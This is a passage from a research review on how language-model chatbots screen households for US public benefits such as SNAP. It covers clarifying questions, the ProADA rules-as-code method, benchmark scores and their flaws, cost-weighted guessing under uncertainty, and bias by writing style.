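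The results for rambling users are some evidence against asking questions in batches. A request for six facts tends to produce a long reply, and the models had trouble picking out the requirements when long replies included irrelevant details. Users who contradicted themselves would have corrected the error if asked to clarify, but the models mostly searched without first resolving the contradiction, and extra turns did not make up for this.

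None of this measures how many applicants give up. The impatient user in HoosierHelp complains about the number of questions but keeps answering, whereas real applicants can quit. The best interview length and batch size therefore remain matters of judgment. A sensible compromise would be for the model to start by grouping a few easy questions it always needs answered, such as the state and the names and ages of the people in the home, and then ask one at a time about facts that matter only after a particular answer.

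#### Number and quality of questions

Asking more questions does not reliably produce better results. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes 38 simulated consultations in which the client reveals important information gradually. Across 13 models, the average number of rounds had almost no correlation with success (0.07), while a rating of how targeted and logically ordered the questions were had a correlation of 0.87. However, most of the models used three to five rounds, so there was little variation to measure, and the questions in a successful conversation may look well chosen in hindsight.

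Huang and colleagues found that conversation length did matter when many facts were missing. In their logic problems, the correlation between the number of turns and gathering enough information rose from 0.19 to 0.66 as the number of missing facts grew. The two findings are compatible because a model needs only one good question when a household has one unknown fact, but has to keep asking when there are five.

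### How directly prompted models fail

In BeNYfits, the models that simply followed the prompts did little better than random guessing. The next section covers their F1 scores alongside ProADA. Toles and colleagues read the conversations and identified several recurring faults, which they described but did not count. They cautioned that it is hard to trace a wrong prediction to a particular bad question.

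Models often declared that they had enough information when they didn't. Llama 3.1 8B asked an average of 6.4 questions per household in the Representative set, where households ask about 9.8 programs. That is fewer than one question per program, although each program depends on an average of 4.7 facts. Quick disqualifications and overlap between programs reduce the number of questions needed, but hardly by that much.

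Other models repeatedly asked slight variations of the same question. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 82 questions per household in the Representative set and frequently reached the limit without finishing. Its larger size evidently did not help it stop at the right time.

The prompts refer to "any member of the user's household", but the models often asked only about the user. When a program's rules applied to individuals, they rarely asked how many people lived in the home. If a 40-year-old lives with a grandmother who qualifies for a rent exemption for older tenants, a model that asks only about the 40-year-old will miss the exemption. The researchers found that such wrongful exclusions substantially reduced recall.

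Even when a model did ask about several household members, it often mixed them up or didn't make clear whom it meant. For example, "Are you working?" is ambiguous after three messages about a teenage son. ProADA also had this problem, but the researchers noticed that it did better when users gave their relatives' names. Asking for first names, or labels such as "older son", is an easy precaution.

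Models that had read the rules of a child care program asked for the child's age without first checking that the household included a child. They had in effect inferred a child from the rules, though the applicant had never mentioned one. An applicant without children cannot answer such a question correctly, and a model that has already assumed a child may go on to overestimate the household's size.

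The models also overlooked unusual households, such as those with an adult dependent or a 17-year-old who earns wages. A web form with a fixed list of questions would avoid several of these faults, because its designer has already decided to ask who lives in the home. But someone has to rewrite the form when the rules change.

#### Newer models

Most of these models date from 2024. The published version of the paper adds two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini. Claude 3.7 still stopped early when prompted directly. It asked 8.9 questions per household in the Representative set, and its average F1 across both sets was below that of random guessing.

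The August 2026 tests by Huang and colleagues are more recent but do not involve benefits. They used problems with a known number of missing facts, and the models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models almost always recognized that something was missing. In logic problems, they wrongly said that nothing was missing in only 0.6% of cases. They were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. When two were missing, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high.

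Identifying the missing facts was even harder. No model named exactly the right pair in more than 40% of these problems, and telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little. The models solved the problems when the researchers supplied the missing values, so what they struggled with was asking for the right facts.

A poor first question did little harm if the model followed it with a useful one. In such conversations, 12 of the 14 models obtained enough information at rates within five percentage points of their rates in conversations that began well. In the models' written reasoning, mentioning the specific missing facts was associated with recovering from a bad start, but noting only that information was missing had almost no association with it. A list of facts to check may therefore help a benefits chatbot more than a general warning that applicants leave things out.

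Models newer than those of 2024 therefore still seem to stop asking questions early. It's less clear whether they still mix up relatives or invent children, because the newer tests used logic problems, medical cases and service referrals rather than the details of a six-person household.

### Public Benefits Bench

Public Benefits Bench, a June 2026 study by Vals AI, tested newer models on SNAP itself. Conversation alone raised the average score by about 24.5 percentage points, and web search alone raised it by about 4.5.

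The scores come from 230 of the benchmark's 459 scenarios. In each conversation, GPT-5.5 plays the client, using a question and some notes, and the model under test responds. Claude Opus 4.7 then grades the conversation against about seven criteria, and the score is the share of criteria met. Claude's grades agreed with those of SNAP experts 80.6% of the time.

Only 34 of the 230 scenarios concern people who have not yet applied. The average score on these was 59.7% with both search and conversation, close to the overall average of 58.4%. On the 22 scenarios about household composition, it was 55.1%. This slightly lower score fits the trouble with household members in BeNYfits, but 22 scenarios are too few for a three-point difference to be strong evidence. Vals AI's experts did observe that accuracy fell when a question combined household composition with deductions and state limits.

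#### Whose questions produced the gain?

Vals AI attributes the benefit of conversation to the models' follow-up questions, which it compares to a caseworker's interview. The sample conversation it published doesn't fit that explanation, because the model never asks the client for a fact. The client asks how long SNAP benefits stay on a Missouri payment card after eligibility ends, and the model replies with a long explanation but no questions. The client then sends five sets of follow-up questions, which the model answers at length, and finishes by summarizing the advice.

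The client's notes are a further problem. They describe a good answer rather than a person's circumstances, such as when the case closed, how much is left on the card and when the last deposit arrived. One note reads "Warn against building large balances due to theft risk", and another is about explaining which expiry rule the state has chosen. There are five notes, the same as the number of criteria the judge used to grade the answer. The client's first follow-up asks which rule Missouri uses, a point listed in the notes as something the answer should cover.

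If other scenarios work this way, some of the 24.5 points come from a client that prompts the model for what the graders are looking for. Vals AI chose GPT-5.5 to play the client because it followed its instructions with 99.89% fidelity. But a client that closely follows notes like these steers the model more effectively, which makes the problem worse.

One conversation can't show how common this is. Vals AI also describes a scenario in which someone in Indiana asks whether a one-time work bonus affects SNAP, and the notes include the amount and how often such a bonus might come. The model needs these facts and could get them by asking a good question. The overall gain probably comes from both effects. The published table counts web searches per scenario but not the models' questions, so the comparison of 24.5 points with 4.5 is good evidence that conversation improves scores but weak evidence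 that clarifying questions do.

A rerun could separate the two effects by limiting the client's notes to facts about the household and having the client answer questions without asking any of its own. A model would then gain from the conversation only if it asked questions.

#### The October 2026 ranking

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in October, 76.93%. The June leader, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 68.1%. Claude Fable 5.1 came second in October with 74.90%, and Meta's Wonder Full came third with 73.75%. Newer models are not always better at this task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.64%, well below Opus 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59.34%, slightly below the older GPT-5.5.

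Vals AI has tested the models added since June only with search and conversation together, so readers can't tell from the scores how much each contributes, or whether the best current models have started to ask the client more questions.

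## Turning the rules into a program that finds the missing facts

The directly prompted models in BeNYfits had to choose each question and decide when they had enough information, and they did both badly. Toles and colleagues built ProADA (Program Synthesis Adaptive Decision Agent) so that ordinary software would do both instead. A language model translates the eligibility rules into code, and whenever the code needs a missing fact, the next question is about that fact.

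### How ProADA works

Before the conversation starts, a code-writing model, usually GPT-4o, reads the rules of each benefits program and writes a checker, a short Python function that looks up facts in a record of the household and returns "eligible" or "not eligible". The model also defines whether each fact is a whole number, a decimal, or one of a fixed list of values such as "yes" and "no".

1. ProADA runs the checker on an empty record.
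2. The checker stops at the first fact it can't find. Python calls this a key error, and it would normally crash the software.
3. ProADA passes the name of the missing fact, the relevant code, the rules and the conversation so far to a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, which asks the applicant a question.
4. The second model converts the reply to an allowed value and adds it to the record. If the reply fits none of the allowed values, ProADA spends up to three turns trying to clarify it.
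5. ProADA runs the checker again from the start. The conversation ends when the checker for every benefits program has returned a verdict.

All the checkers share one record, so an age given for one benefit can be used for the others. The code-writing model receives the names of facts already in use so that it doesn't create a second name for the same fact. Its instructions also forbid default values, which would let a checker decide eligibility without asking for the missing fact.

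#### Train & Earn

Train & Earn is one of the 82 programs in BeNYfits. In the Toles and colleagues simplified version, applicants must be out of work. Men who have to register for selective service, the US draft register, must have done so. Applicants must also be a homeless or runaway youth, be or have been in foster care, or live in a household that gets SNAP. In pseudocode, the checker and the loop around it look like this:

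```
train_and_earn(facts):
    if facts[working] = yes: return "not eligible"
    if facts[must_register] = yes:
        if facts[registered] = no: return "not eligible"
    if facts[homeless_or_runaway] = yes: return "eligible"
    if facts[foster_care] = yes: return "eligible"
    if facts[household_gets_snap] = yes: return "eligible"
    return "not eligible"
```

facts = empty record
repeat:
    run train_and_earn(facts)
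    if it returns a verdict: stop
    if it cannot find a fact: ask, and store the answer
```

Suppose the applicant is a 20-year-old man who is out of work, has registered and used to be in foster care.

| Run | First fact the checker can't find | Value stored after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | working | no |
| 2 | must_register | yes |
| 3 | registered | yes |
| 4 | homeless_or_runaway | no |
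| 5 | foster_care | yes |
| 6 | none | verdict: eligible |

The sixth run ends before the line about SNAP, so ProADA never asks about it. If he had been working, the first answer would have ended the conversation.

The paper's example dialogue skips the question about homelessness on the grounds that a youth can't register for selective service. This is risky because men register at 18 and a youth program may well accept a homeless 20-year-old. A checker includes the question unless the model that writes its code builds in the same assumption.

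#### What the loop guarantees

A checker that returns a verdict has not read any of the missing facts, so they could not have changed the result. ProADA therefore never gives a verdict too early if the code and the recorded answers are correct.

ProADA can still ask more questions than necessary. For example, the mother of two who earns $2,400 a month and whose brother earns $900 passes the income test whether or not they share food, but a checker that had both wages would still stop to ask if they do. ProADA also asks for facts in the order the code reads them, which may not be the most informative order. Because each question fills one entry in the record, an applicant who volunteers several facts in one reply may have to repeat some.

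### Scores on BeNYfits

Toles and colleagues compared ProADA with direct prompting and with ReAct, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each step. Their main measure, turn-weighted F1, mildly penalizes long conversations and is calculated from averages over the Diverse and Representative sets. For ProADA, an F1 of 56.2 with 20.4 questions gives a turn-weighted F1 of 56.2 ÷ (1 + 20.4/100) = 46.7. The table uses the published conference version of the paper. Asterisks mark pairs of scores that appear in the opposite order in that version, as explained below.

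| Method | Model | F1, Diverse | F1, Representative | Average F1 | Average questions | Turn-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | none | 48.9* | 23.6* | 36.3 | 0 | 36.3 |
| Direct | Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6 | 22.5 | 33.6 | 6.0 | 31.7 |
| Direct | Llama 3.1 70B | 54.3 | 27.2 | 40.8 | 61.7 | 25.2 |
| Direct | GPT-4o | 45.0* | 31.2* | 38.1 | 27.2 | 29.9 |
| Direct | Claude 3.7 | 43.7 | 17.9 | 30.8 | 10.4 | 27.9 |
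| ReAct | Llama 3.1 8B | 40.4 | 26.1 | 33.2 | 10.2 | 30.2 |
| ReAct | Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3 | 26.1 | 42.2 | 23.7 | 34.1 |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 50.4 | 20.9 | 35.7 | 15.8 | 30.8 |
| ReAct | Claude 3.7 | 41.3 | 16.4 | 28.8 | 33.6 | 21.6 |
| ProADA | Llama 3.1 70B, code by GPT-4o | 58.7 | 53.7 | 56.2 | 20.4 | 46.7 |
| ProADA | Llama 3.1 70B, code by Claude 3.7 | 57.0 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 22.0 | 47.1 |

Flipping a coin requires no questions, so its turn-weighted score is higher than that of every prompted model. ProADA is the only method clearly better than chance on both sets. Most of its lead comes from the Representative set, where few households are eligible and the prompted models wrongly classified many as eligible. On the Diverse set, ProADA scored about the same as Llama 3.1 70B with ReAct and still missed about half of the eligible cases. Two of the researchers screened 83 household-program pairs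 from that set themselves and were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 66.8% for ProADA.

In the study with 58 people on a New York campus, ProADA's users reported an accuracy of 81.3%, compared with 42.1% for users of GPT-4o with ReAct. The participants judged accuracy themselves, and people who use a screener because they don't know the rules are poorly placed to judge whether its answers are correct.

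#### Mistakes in the published table

The published table and the earlier preprint both list the marked scores for the two sets the opposite way round from what a coin flip would give. A coin flip finds half of the eligible cases, and its precision equals the share of cases that are eligible, b, so its F1 is b ÷ (b + 0.5). That gives 48.9 for the Diverse set, where 47.9% of cases are eligible, and 23.6 for the Representative set, where 15.4% are.

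The published accuracy, recall and precision for directly prompted GPT-4o imply that 15.4% of cases were eligible in the row labelled Diverse and 47.9% in the row labelled Representative, so these two rows also appear to be swapped. The swaps don't affect the averages, but they make ProADA look much further above chance on the Diverse set than it was, and much closer to chance on the Representative set.

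Other entries look like copying errors. The Diverse scores for o3-mini, which the table above leaves out, are identical to those of ProADA's first run on the Representative set. One ReAct run with Llama 3.1 8B has the same scores for both sets.

ProADA's averages match its listed runs only if they include a fourth run, in which GPT-4o asked the questions and ProADA could not ask for clarification. Without that run, the average F1 would be 56.4 instead of 56.2. Given the table's inconsistencies, small differences between the prompted models mean little. The main result still holds, because ProADA scored at least 48 on the Representative set in each of the other three runs, while no prompted model averaged more than about 31 on that set.

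### Answers that go wrong

A correct checker can still give the wrong verdict if the record is wrong. ProADA's mix-ups between household members happen this way. The code usually lists the members properly by number, but the model that generates the questions confuses which person each number refers to. If a grandmother's age is entered under her grandson, the checker can't detect the error.

Toles and colleagues also tested how well ProADA converts replies to allowed values. For each of 17 questions, they gave six versions of the same answer, such as "1", "onee" and "I don't live with anyone else". ProADA recorded the wrong value in two of 102 trials. Two errors are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but a 2% risk per answer would mean about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong entry over 20 questions, although many such errors would not change a verdict.

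#### When the applicant doesn't know

None of the six versions was "I don't know". The Toles and colleagues preprint lists that as a reply ProADA could not recover from, because a checker can't continue without a value. The published paper drops that item and adds the clarification step. Average F1 rose from 51.8 to 56.2 with the step, but single runs without it ranged from 43.4 to 59.3, so the difference could be due to chance.

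Clarification helps when someone has misspelled a word or misunderstood the question, but not when they don't know the answer, such as how much their sister earns. The paper does not describe what happens if the three extra turns fail. The checker still requires a value, so ProADA must either make one up or stop without deciding eligibility.

A third value, "unknown", would fix this, though this is a proposal and not a tested feature of ProADA. When the checker reaches a fact the applicant doesn't know, the software would try every allowed value and collect the resulting verdicts.

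```
verdicts(facts, unknown):
    run the checker on facts
    if it returns a verdict: return that verdict
    key = the fact it cannot find
    if key is in unknown:
        return all verdicts from trying each allowed value of key
    ask about key
    add the answer to facts, or add key to unknown
    start again
```

Suppose a Train & Earn applicant meets the work and registration rules and isn't homeless, but doesn't know whether a year spent with an aunt counted as foster care. If it did, the checker returns "eligible". If it didn't, the result depends on whether the household gets SNAP. An applicant whose household gets SNAP is therefore eligible either way, and the foster care question can stay unanswered. If the household doesn't get SNAP, eligibility depends on the foster care answer, and the screener can tell the applicant that this is the fact to find out.

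The same method would spare the mother the needless question about food, because the software would try both answers first and ask only if the verdicts differed. An unknown income has too many possible values to try, but a constraint solver, software that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, could check whether any possible income makes the household eligible and whether any makes it ineligible.

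### Mistakes in the code

A mistake in the checker produces the same wrong answer for everyone in the same situation, whereas a chatbot that misapplies a rule for one applicant may get it right for the next. When Qwen 32B wrote the code instead of GPT-4o, F1 on the Diverse set fell from 58.7 to 21.9, and the system found only 14% of eligible cases.

The preprint's instructions to the code-writing model illustrate how such mistakes happen. They include a sample checker that is supposed to go through a household's dependents one by one. But the record stores the number of dependents as text, and the sample runs its check once for each character. For a household with three dependents, the text "3" is one character long, so the sample checks one person and skips the other two. A family in which only the second child qualifies would get a "no". The published version of the instructions no longer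 shows this sample.

A developer who spots such a mistake can correct it once for everybody, which isn't possible with a chatbot's reasoning. Toles and colleagues recommend having people review the code and running automatic tests on it. They attribute many of the errors in ProADA's code to missing background knowledge, such as how New York defines a dependent for tax purposes, and a reviewer would need that knowledge too.

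### Hand-written formulas in PeerCoPilot

People can write the rules themselves to avoid the mistakes a model might make when generating them. *PeerCoPilot* (Mo, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for staff at a New Jersey organization that supports people with mental health and substance use conditions. When a staff member describes someone's situation, GPT-4 extracts facts such as age, monthly income and savings. Formulas that the researchers translated by hand from government websites then assess whether the person is likely to qualify for benefits such as Medicaid, and GPT-4 includes the result in its reply.

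PeerCoPilot thus starts from what the user has already written, whereas ProADA starts from an empty record. But PeerCoPilot doesn't use its formulas to choose its questions. A separate part of the system prompts GPT-4 for follow-up questions about the person's general wellbeing, such as "Do you have transportation?" If a description leaves out savings, the system won't necessarily ask about them next. A system could easily combine the two approaches by extracting facts from the first message, then running ProADA's loop on the partly filled record.

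Mo and colleagues tested the assistant with 15 staff members and six clients, and over 90% supported using it. The tests covered ease of use and the quality of its suggestions, but not the accuracy of its eligibility assessments. Hand-written formulas are practical for only a limited number of benefits, because someone has to revise each formula when the rules change.

### Georgetown's tests on SNAP and Medicaid policy

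BeNYfits uses short plain-English summaries, but the manuals that agencies follow can run to thousands of pages. Researchers at Georgetown University tested whether models could turn actual state policy into code, a practice called "rules as code". The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025) says the work ran from June 2024 to February 2025, so the models tested are now old. The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* gives the full results of the four experiments.

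In the first two, the researchers asked models to explain the rules. When the models had no policy documents, their answers about a program's full eligibility criteria averaged 2 out of 5 for completeness. Supplying the documents didn't guarantee a good answer. When asked who is eligible for SNAP in Georgia, GPT-4o gave an age range of 53 to 59 as the first criterion, apparently from a passage about work rules. A checker that applied this age limit would turn away most of the state's eligible households.

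The third experiment replaced open questions with a template. The researchers listed the rules that a SNAP checker needs, such as the income limit for each household size, and GPT-4o filled in the values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. From memory, it got none of the income or asset limits right. When the system retrieved passages from the state manuals, it got everything right except one category in each state. In Georgia, that category was how long a household's approval lasts. The document collection lacked the passage with the answer, but the model supplied a value anyway, much as models fill in missing facts about a household.

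#### Three ways to ask for code

In the fourth experiment, GPT-4o wrote Python code to decide whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. The researchers gave it an excerpt from the state manual that they had checked for completeness. They tried three approaches.

- With a short prompt, the code ran unreliably and gave wrong results. At one point it looked up the school status of 16- and 17-year-olds, which it had never collected, and crashed.
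- With detailed instructions about inputs, logic and testing, the code was the best of the three but only partly correct.
- With separate steps for a summary, pseudocode and finally Python, errors accumulated. The summary left out exemptions for people aged 51 to 59. The pseudocode exempted all caregivers without checking whom they cared for. The final code didn't run.

ProADA relies on the same kind of event as the crash over school status. An ordinary program fails when it reaches a fact that nobody has collected, whereas ProADA asks for it. The detailed instructions instead had the model choose default values for optional facts, which prevents crashes. ProADA's ban on default values is safer because a default can hide a missing fact. If the default for "cares for a child under six" is "no", a parent who was never asked loses an exemption without anyone noticing.

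The experiment covered only one rule in one state, and the researchers judged the code by reading it because they had no test cases from policy experts. The results show the kinds of mistakes to look for, but not how often a model makes them.

### Newer work on generated rules

Models have improved at this kind of translation. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) had models turn tax rules and case facts into code that a logic engine could run. OpenAI's o3 did best when it translated both without worked examples. Tax law has thresholds and exceptions like those in benefits law, so the result is encouraging, but the models were given the facts of each case and didn't need to ask for them.

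*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tests a system in which a model writes the rules and a constraint solver applies them. The 225 test cases covered UK immigration, insurance and an invented law on spacecraft, and included exceptions to exceptions. The solver got all of them right, but the answer key came from the same encoded rules, so the result shows only that the solver applied the rules consistently. LegalBench, an outside benchmark of legal tasks, provides a better test. On 949 of its cases, the system was more accurate than each of three leading models. All three researchers work for Aethis, which develops the system.

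Their results for ordinary chatbots are also relevant to benefits screening. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got seven of the 68 spacecraft cases wrong, each time by rejecting someone who qualified, and it got the same seven wrong when each was rerun ten times. A prompt that stressed exemptions cut the wrongful rejections to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals. By April the error rate had dropped from 10% to 1.5%, under the same model name and without any announcement. An agency that tests a chatbot one month can't be sure it will behave the same way the next, whereas a checker changes only when someone edits it.

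*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) used OpenAI's o1 to translate the rules of CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. The system checks whether an agency's stated reason supports its decision, not whether the household is eligible. It was right in 97.7% of tests based on 50 real cases. The faulty examples are fairly easy to detect because the researchers made them by reversing the decision, so that an income above the limit became the reason for an approval.

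Translating a single passage accurately isn't enough. One of the translated rules, for example, makes any household with gross income above the limit ineligible. This matches the passage it came from but leaves out the exemption for households with an older or disabled member. A checker with only that rule would wrongly exclude those households when they exceed the gross limit but meet the other requirements. It would also never ask about age or disability, because its code wouldn't use the answers.

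## Guessing when a fact stays unknown

Some facts stay unknown no matter how well a model asks questions. For such cases, Toles and colleagues included this instruction in the final BeNYfits prompt, "If a user's eligibility is unclear, make your best guess." The model must return only a list of true-or-false values, so it can't mark any of them as a guess.

The instruction includes no criterion for judging one guess better than another. Picking the more likely verdict is the right policy only if wrongly calling a household eligible is as bad as wrongly calling it ineligible.

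### When a guess is defensible

Let p be the probability that a household is eligible, c_FP the cost of a wrongful inclusion and c_FN the cost of a wrongful exclusion. A correct verdict costs nothing. On average, saying "eligible" then costs (1 − p) × c_FP, and saying "ineligible" costs p × c_FN. "Eligible" is the better guess when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN, which rearranges to:

p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

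*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives this derivation, taken from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). The costs need not be money. Elkan also mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

Suppose a household has a 30% chance of being eligible. The table shows the best guess when a wrongful exclusion is nine times as bad as a wrongful inclusion, and the best guess when the two are equally bad.

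| Cost of wrongful inclusion | Cost of wrongful exclusion | Threshold for "eligible" | Average cost of "eligible" | Average cost of "ineligible" | Better guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.7 | 2.7 | Eligible |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.7 | 0.3 | Ineligible |

The facts and the probability are the same in both rows, and the answer changes only because the harm from a wrong answer is different. In the first row, the model should say "eligible" even though it will be wrong 70% of the time.

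Elkan warns that people often measure different costs from different starting points, and shows this mistake in a widely used set of costs for bank loans. In benefits screening, it is easy to forget that eligible households also spend time applying. Suppose Rosa's brother has no income, so the two of them would get about $211 a month if they share food, and suppose the time Rosa spends applying is worth $60. Compared with not applying, applying leaves her $60 worse off if she is ineligible and $151 better off after the first month if she is eligible. In this simple case, the threshold is the cost of applying divided by the value of the benefit, or 60 ÷ (60 + 151), which is 28%. If the benefit lasts six months, the threshold falls to about 5%.

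The $60 is invented, and the calculation assumes that Rosa follows the model's suggestion. But for a benefit worth hundreds of dollars a month, the threshold is probably well below 50%.

### What a question is worth

A question that settles the case removes the risk of a wrong guess, so its value equals the expected loss from the best guess. If a wrongful inclusion counts as 1, that value for the household with a 30% chance of being eligible is 0.7 when exclusion is nine times as bad and 0.3 when the errors are equally bad. The model should ask if the burden on the applicant, in time and irritation, is less than that. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) proves a general version of this rule for robots that receive unclear instructions, showing that asking is best when the answer reduces the expected loss from the decision by more than the burden of the question.

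In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models apply such a rule. The model estimates how likely each possible answer to the user's problem is, simulates replies to several candidate questions, and asks the best one only if the expected gain exceeds a set penalty for asking. In a guessing game, correctly identifying an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, which justified asking more questions about patients. Across this game and tasks in flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

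A question can be informative and still have no value by this measure. In the earlier example of the mother who earns $2,400 and lives with her brother, one of eight equally likely completions made the family ineligible. If a wrongful inclusion counts as a loss of 1, guessing "eligible" has an expected loss of 0.125. Asking whether they share food gains 0.14 bits of information, but "eligible" remains the best guess whatever she answers, so the expected loss doesn't change. Asking only about the brother's wages doesn't help either. Even if he earns $1,500, the family has a 50% chance of being eligible, and "eligible" is at least as good a guess as "ineligible" unless wrongful inclusion is the worse error.

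Together, the two questions settle the case and save the full 0.125. A model that asks about wages first needs 1.25 questions on average, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty per question is less than 0.1. Dong and colleagues' method evaluates only one question ahead, so in principle it would guess here even if the penalty were almost zero.

More reasoning does not necessarily make a model weigh these costs. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased. On household tasks, the researchers' method, which calculates the value of each question, satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask for clarification satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

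### What BeNYfits rewards

BeNYfits doesn't explicitly weight one kind of error against another, but how good its results look depends heavily on which error matters more. In the preprint's best-scoring version of ProADA, the system that uses code to find missing facts, GPT-4o also asked the questions. This version found 39% of eligible household-program pairs in the Diverse set, with 71% precision, and 67% in the Representative set, with 56% precision. In the Diverse set, these percentages imply about 89 wrongful exclusions and 23 wrongful inclusions.

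The best prompted model, Llama 3.1 70B with ReAct, by contrast said "eligible" too often on the Diverse set. It found 62% of eligible pairs, but only 55% of its "eligible" verdicts were right. The next table converts both sets of results into a total cost per 100 pairs and adds a screener that says "eligible" to everyone without asking anything. Toles and colleagues did not test such a screener or calculate these costs, but its results and the costs can be calculated from their published figures.

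| Screener | Diverse, equal costs | Diverse, exclusion nine times as bad | Representative, equal costs | Representative, exclusion nine times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProADA with GPT-4o | 37 | 270 | 13 | 54 |
| ReAct with Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 187 | 36 | 108 |
| "Eligible" for everyone | 52 | 52 | 85 | 85 |

If wrongly excluding someone counts the same as wrongly including them, ProADA does best on both sets. If exclusion counts nine times as much, ProADA still does best on the Representative set but does worst on the Diverse set, where it misses most of the eligible pairs. With equal weights, telling everyone in the Representative set that they are ineligible would give a penalty of about 15, slightly higher than ProADA's, because so few of them qualify.

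#### The score for calling everyone eligible

A screener that calls everyone eligible has a recall of 100%, and its precision equals b, the share of pairs that are eligible. Its F1 is therefore 2b ÷ (1 + b). At the preprint's eligibility rates of 47.9% and 15.5%, its F1 is 64.8 on the Diverse set and 26.8 on the Representative set, an average of 45.8. It asks no questions, so it incurs no penalty, and its turn-weighted F1, the benchmark's main measure, is also 45.8.

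ProADA with GPT-4o scored 47.7, and the best prompted model scored 34.1. A screener that ignored the applicant would have come within two points of ProADA and scored far above every prompted model. The coin flip that Toles and colleagues used as a baseline was too easy to beat.

ProADA still got at least some useful information from its questions. Before the penalty, its average F1 was 55.6, nearly ten points above that of the screener that calls everyone eligible, and it was far better at telling households apart in the Representative set.

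Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) showed in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* why calling everyone eligible can maximize F1. If a classifier has no information that separates one case from another, it maximizes its expected F1 by calling every case positive, however rare positive cases are. With reliable probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1. If the best F1 is 50%, the classifier should label a household eligible at any probability of 25% or more, as if wrongly excluding a household were three times as bad as wrongly including one. If the best F1 is 80%, the threshold rises to 40% and the implied ratio drops to 1.5. The ratio depends on how hard the other cases in the test are, not on how much each error harms households.

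*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that when an AI test gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is always the best policy. It proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a mistake. Benefits screening would need a separate confidence level for each answer. If wrongly excluding an eligible household is nine times as bad as wrongly including an ineligible one, a model that has to guess should be at least 90% sure before it says "ineligible", but only 10% sure before it says "eligible".

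### Where guesses come from

One source for a probability such as 30% is the base rate, the share of all households that qualify. A model can be badly wrong if it applies one group's base rate to another. Elkan gives a formula for the correction, which is easiest to apply to odds. The household's new odds are its old odds multiplied by the new group's base-rate odds and divided by the old group's base-rate odds. A household with a 50% chance of qualifying among the Diverse households would have about a 17% chance among the Representative ones. The formula assumes that eligible households look alike in both groups, and that ineligible ones do too.

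If wrongly excluding someone is as bad as wrongly including them, that correction turns a toss-up into a clear "ineligible", but if it is nine times as bad, "eligible" is still the better guess. For a chatbot, the relevant base rate is the share of people asking it who qualify. That share is probably higher than in the whole population, since people who ask about food assistance tend to be short of money.

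The models in BeNYfits did not have the base rates, and their verdicts matched those rates poorly. Llama 3.1 70B with ReAct called about 54% of pairs eligible in the Diverse set and 34% in the Representative set, where the true share was less than half that. Some of those verdicts followed from what the applicant had said, but the excess suggests that the model's guesses poorly reflected how rare eligibility was.

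#### Silence and default assumptions

Models can also treat a missing fact as a "no", as they often did in the medical tests. Whether that is reasonable depends on where the information came from. If an applicant has filled in a form that asks for all household income, a blank beside child support probably means there is none. If the applicant has only sent a two-line message to a chatbot, the fact that it doesn't mention child support is not a good reason to assume there is none.

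*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether models can follow an explicit rule for handling missing facts. It gave six models the same facts with three different instructions: treat missing facts as unknown, as false, or as false only for listed subjects. The instruction changed the right answer in 192 of the scenarios. Models got from 18% (Llama 4 Scout) to 99% (Llama 4 Maverick) of these right under all three instructions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 77%.

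The models' most common mistake was answering "unknown" about a listed subject when the instruction made the answer "false", the opposite of the mistake in the medical tests. When the researchers had them choose an action, every model except Maverick requested more information in 21% to 46% of the cases it should have denied. But four of the six models never treated silence as a "no" on a subject outside the list. The medical descriptions came with no rule about silence, so an explicit instruction may prevent many bad guesses while causing some needless questions.

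A screener can also learn more from what an applicant leaves out if its question names specific kinds of income. If it asks, "Does anyone in your home get any other money, such as child support or a pension?" and the applicant mentions only a pension, the screener has some reason to assume that no one in the home gets child support.

Other guesses come from what a model treats as typical. *LUCid* (2026) reports that models that weren't told where a user lived mostly gave answers suited to the United States or another Western country, without asking or pointing out the gap. For SNAP, a model might similarly apply the 130% income limit everywhere and reject households in states that use 200%.

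#### How a person writes

A user's writing style and earlier messages can also affect the answer. For *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) wrote 100 yes-or-no questions about 50 US government benefits. Each benefit had one question where the person was eligible and one where the person was not. Before each question, the researchers inserted one of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The participants had separately reported their gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics, and the benefits questions were the same for everyone.

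Llama 3 and Qwen3 were both less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they were eligible than to tell men, although gender didn't affect eligibility. The researchers measured whether answers were consistent between groups, not whether they were correct, so the result doesn't show how many people would have received a wrong verdict.

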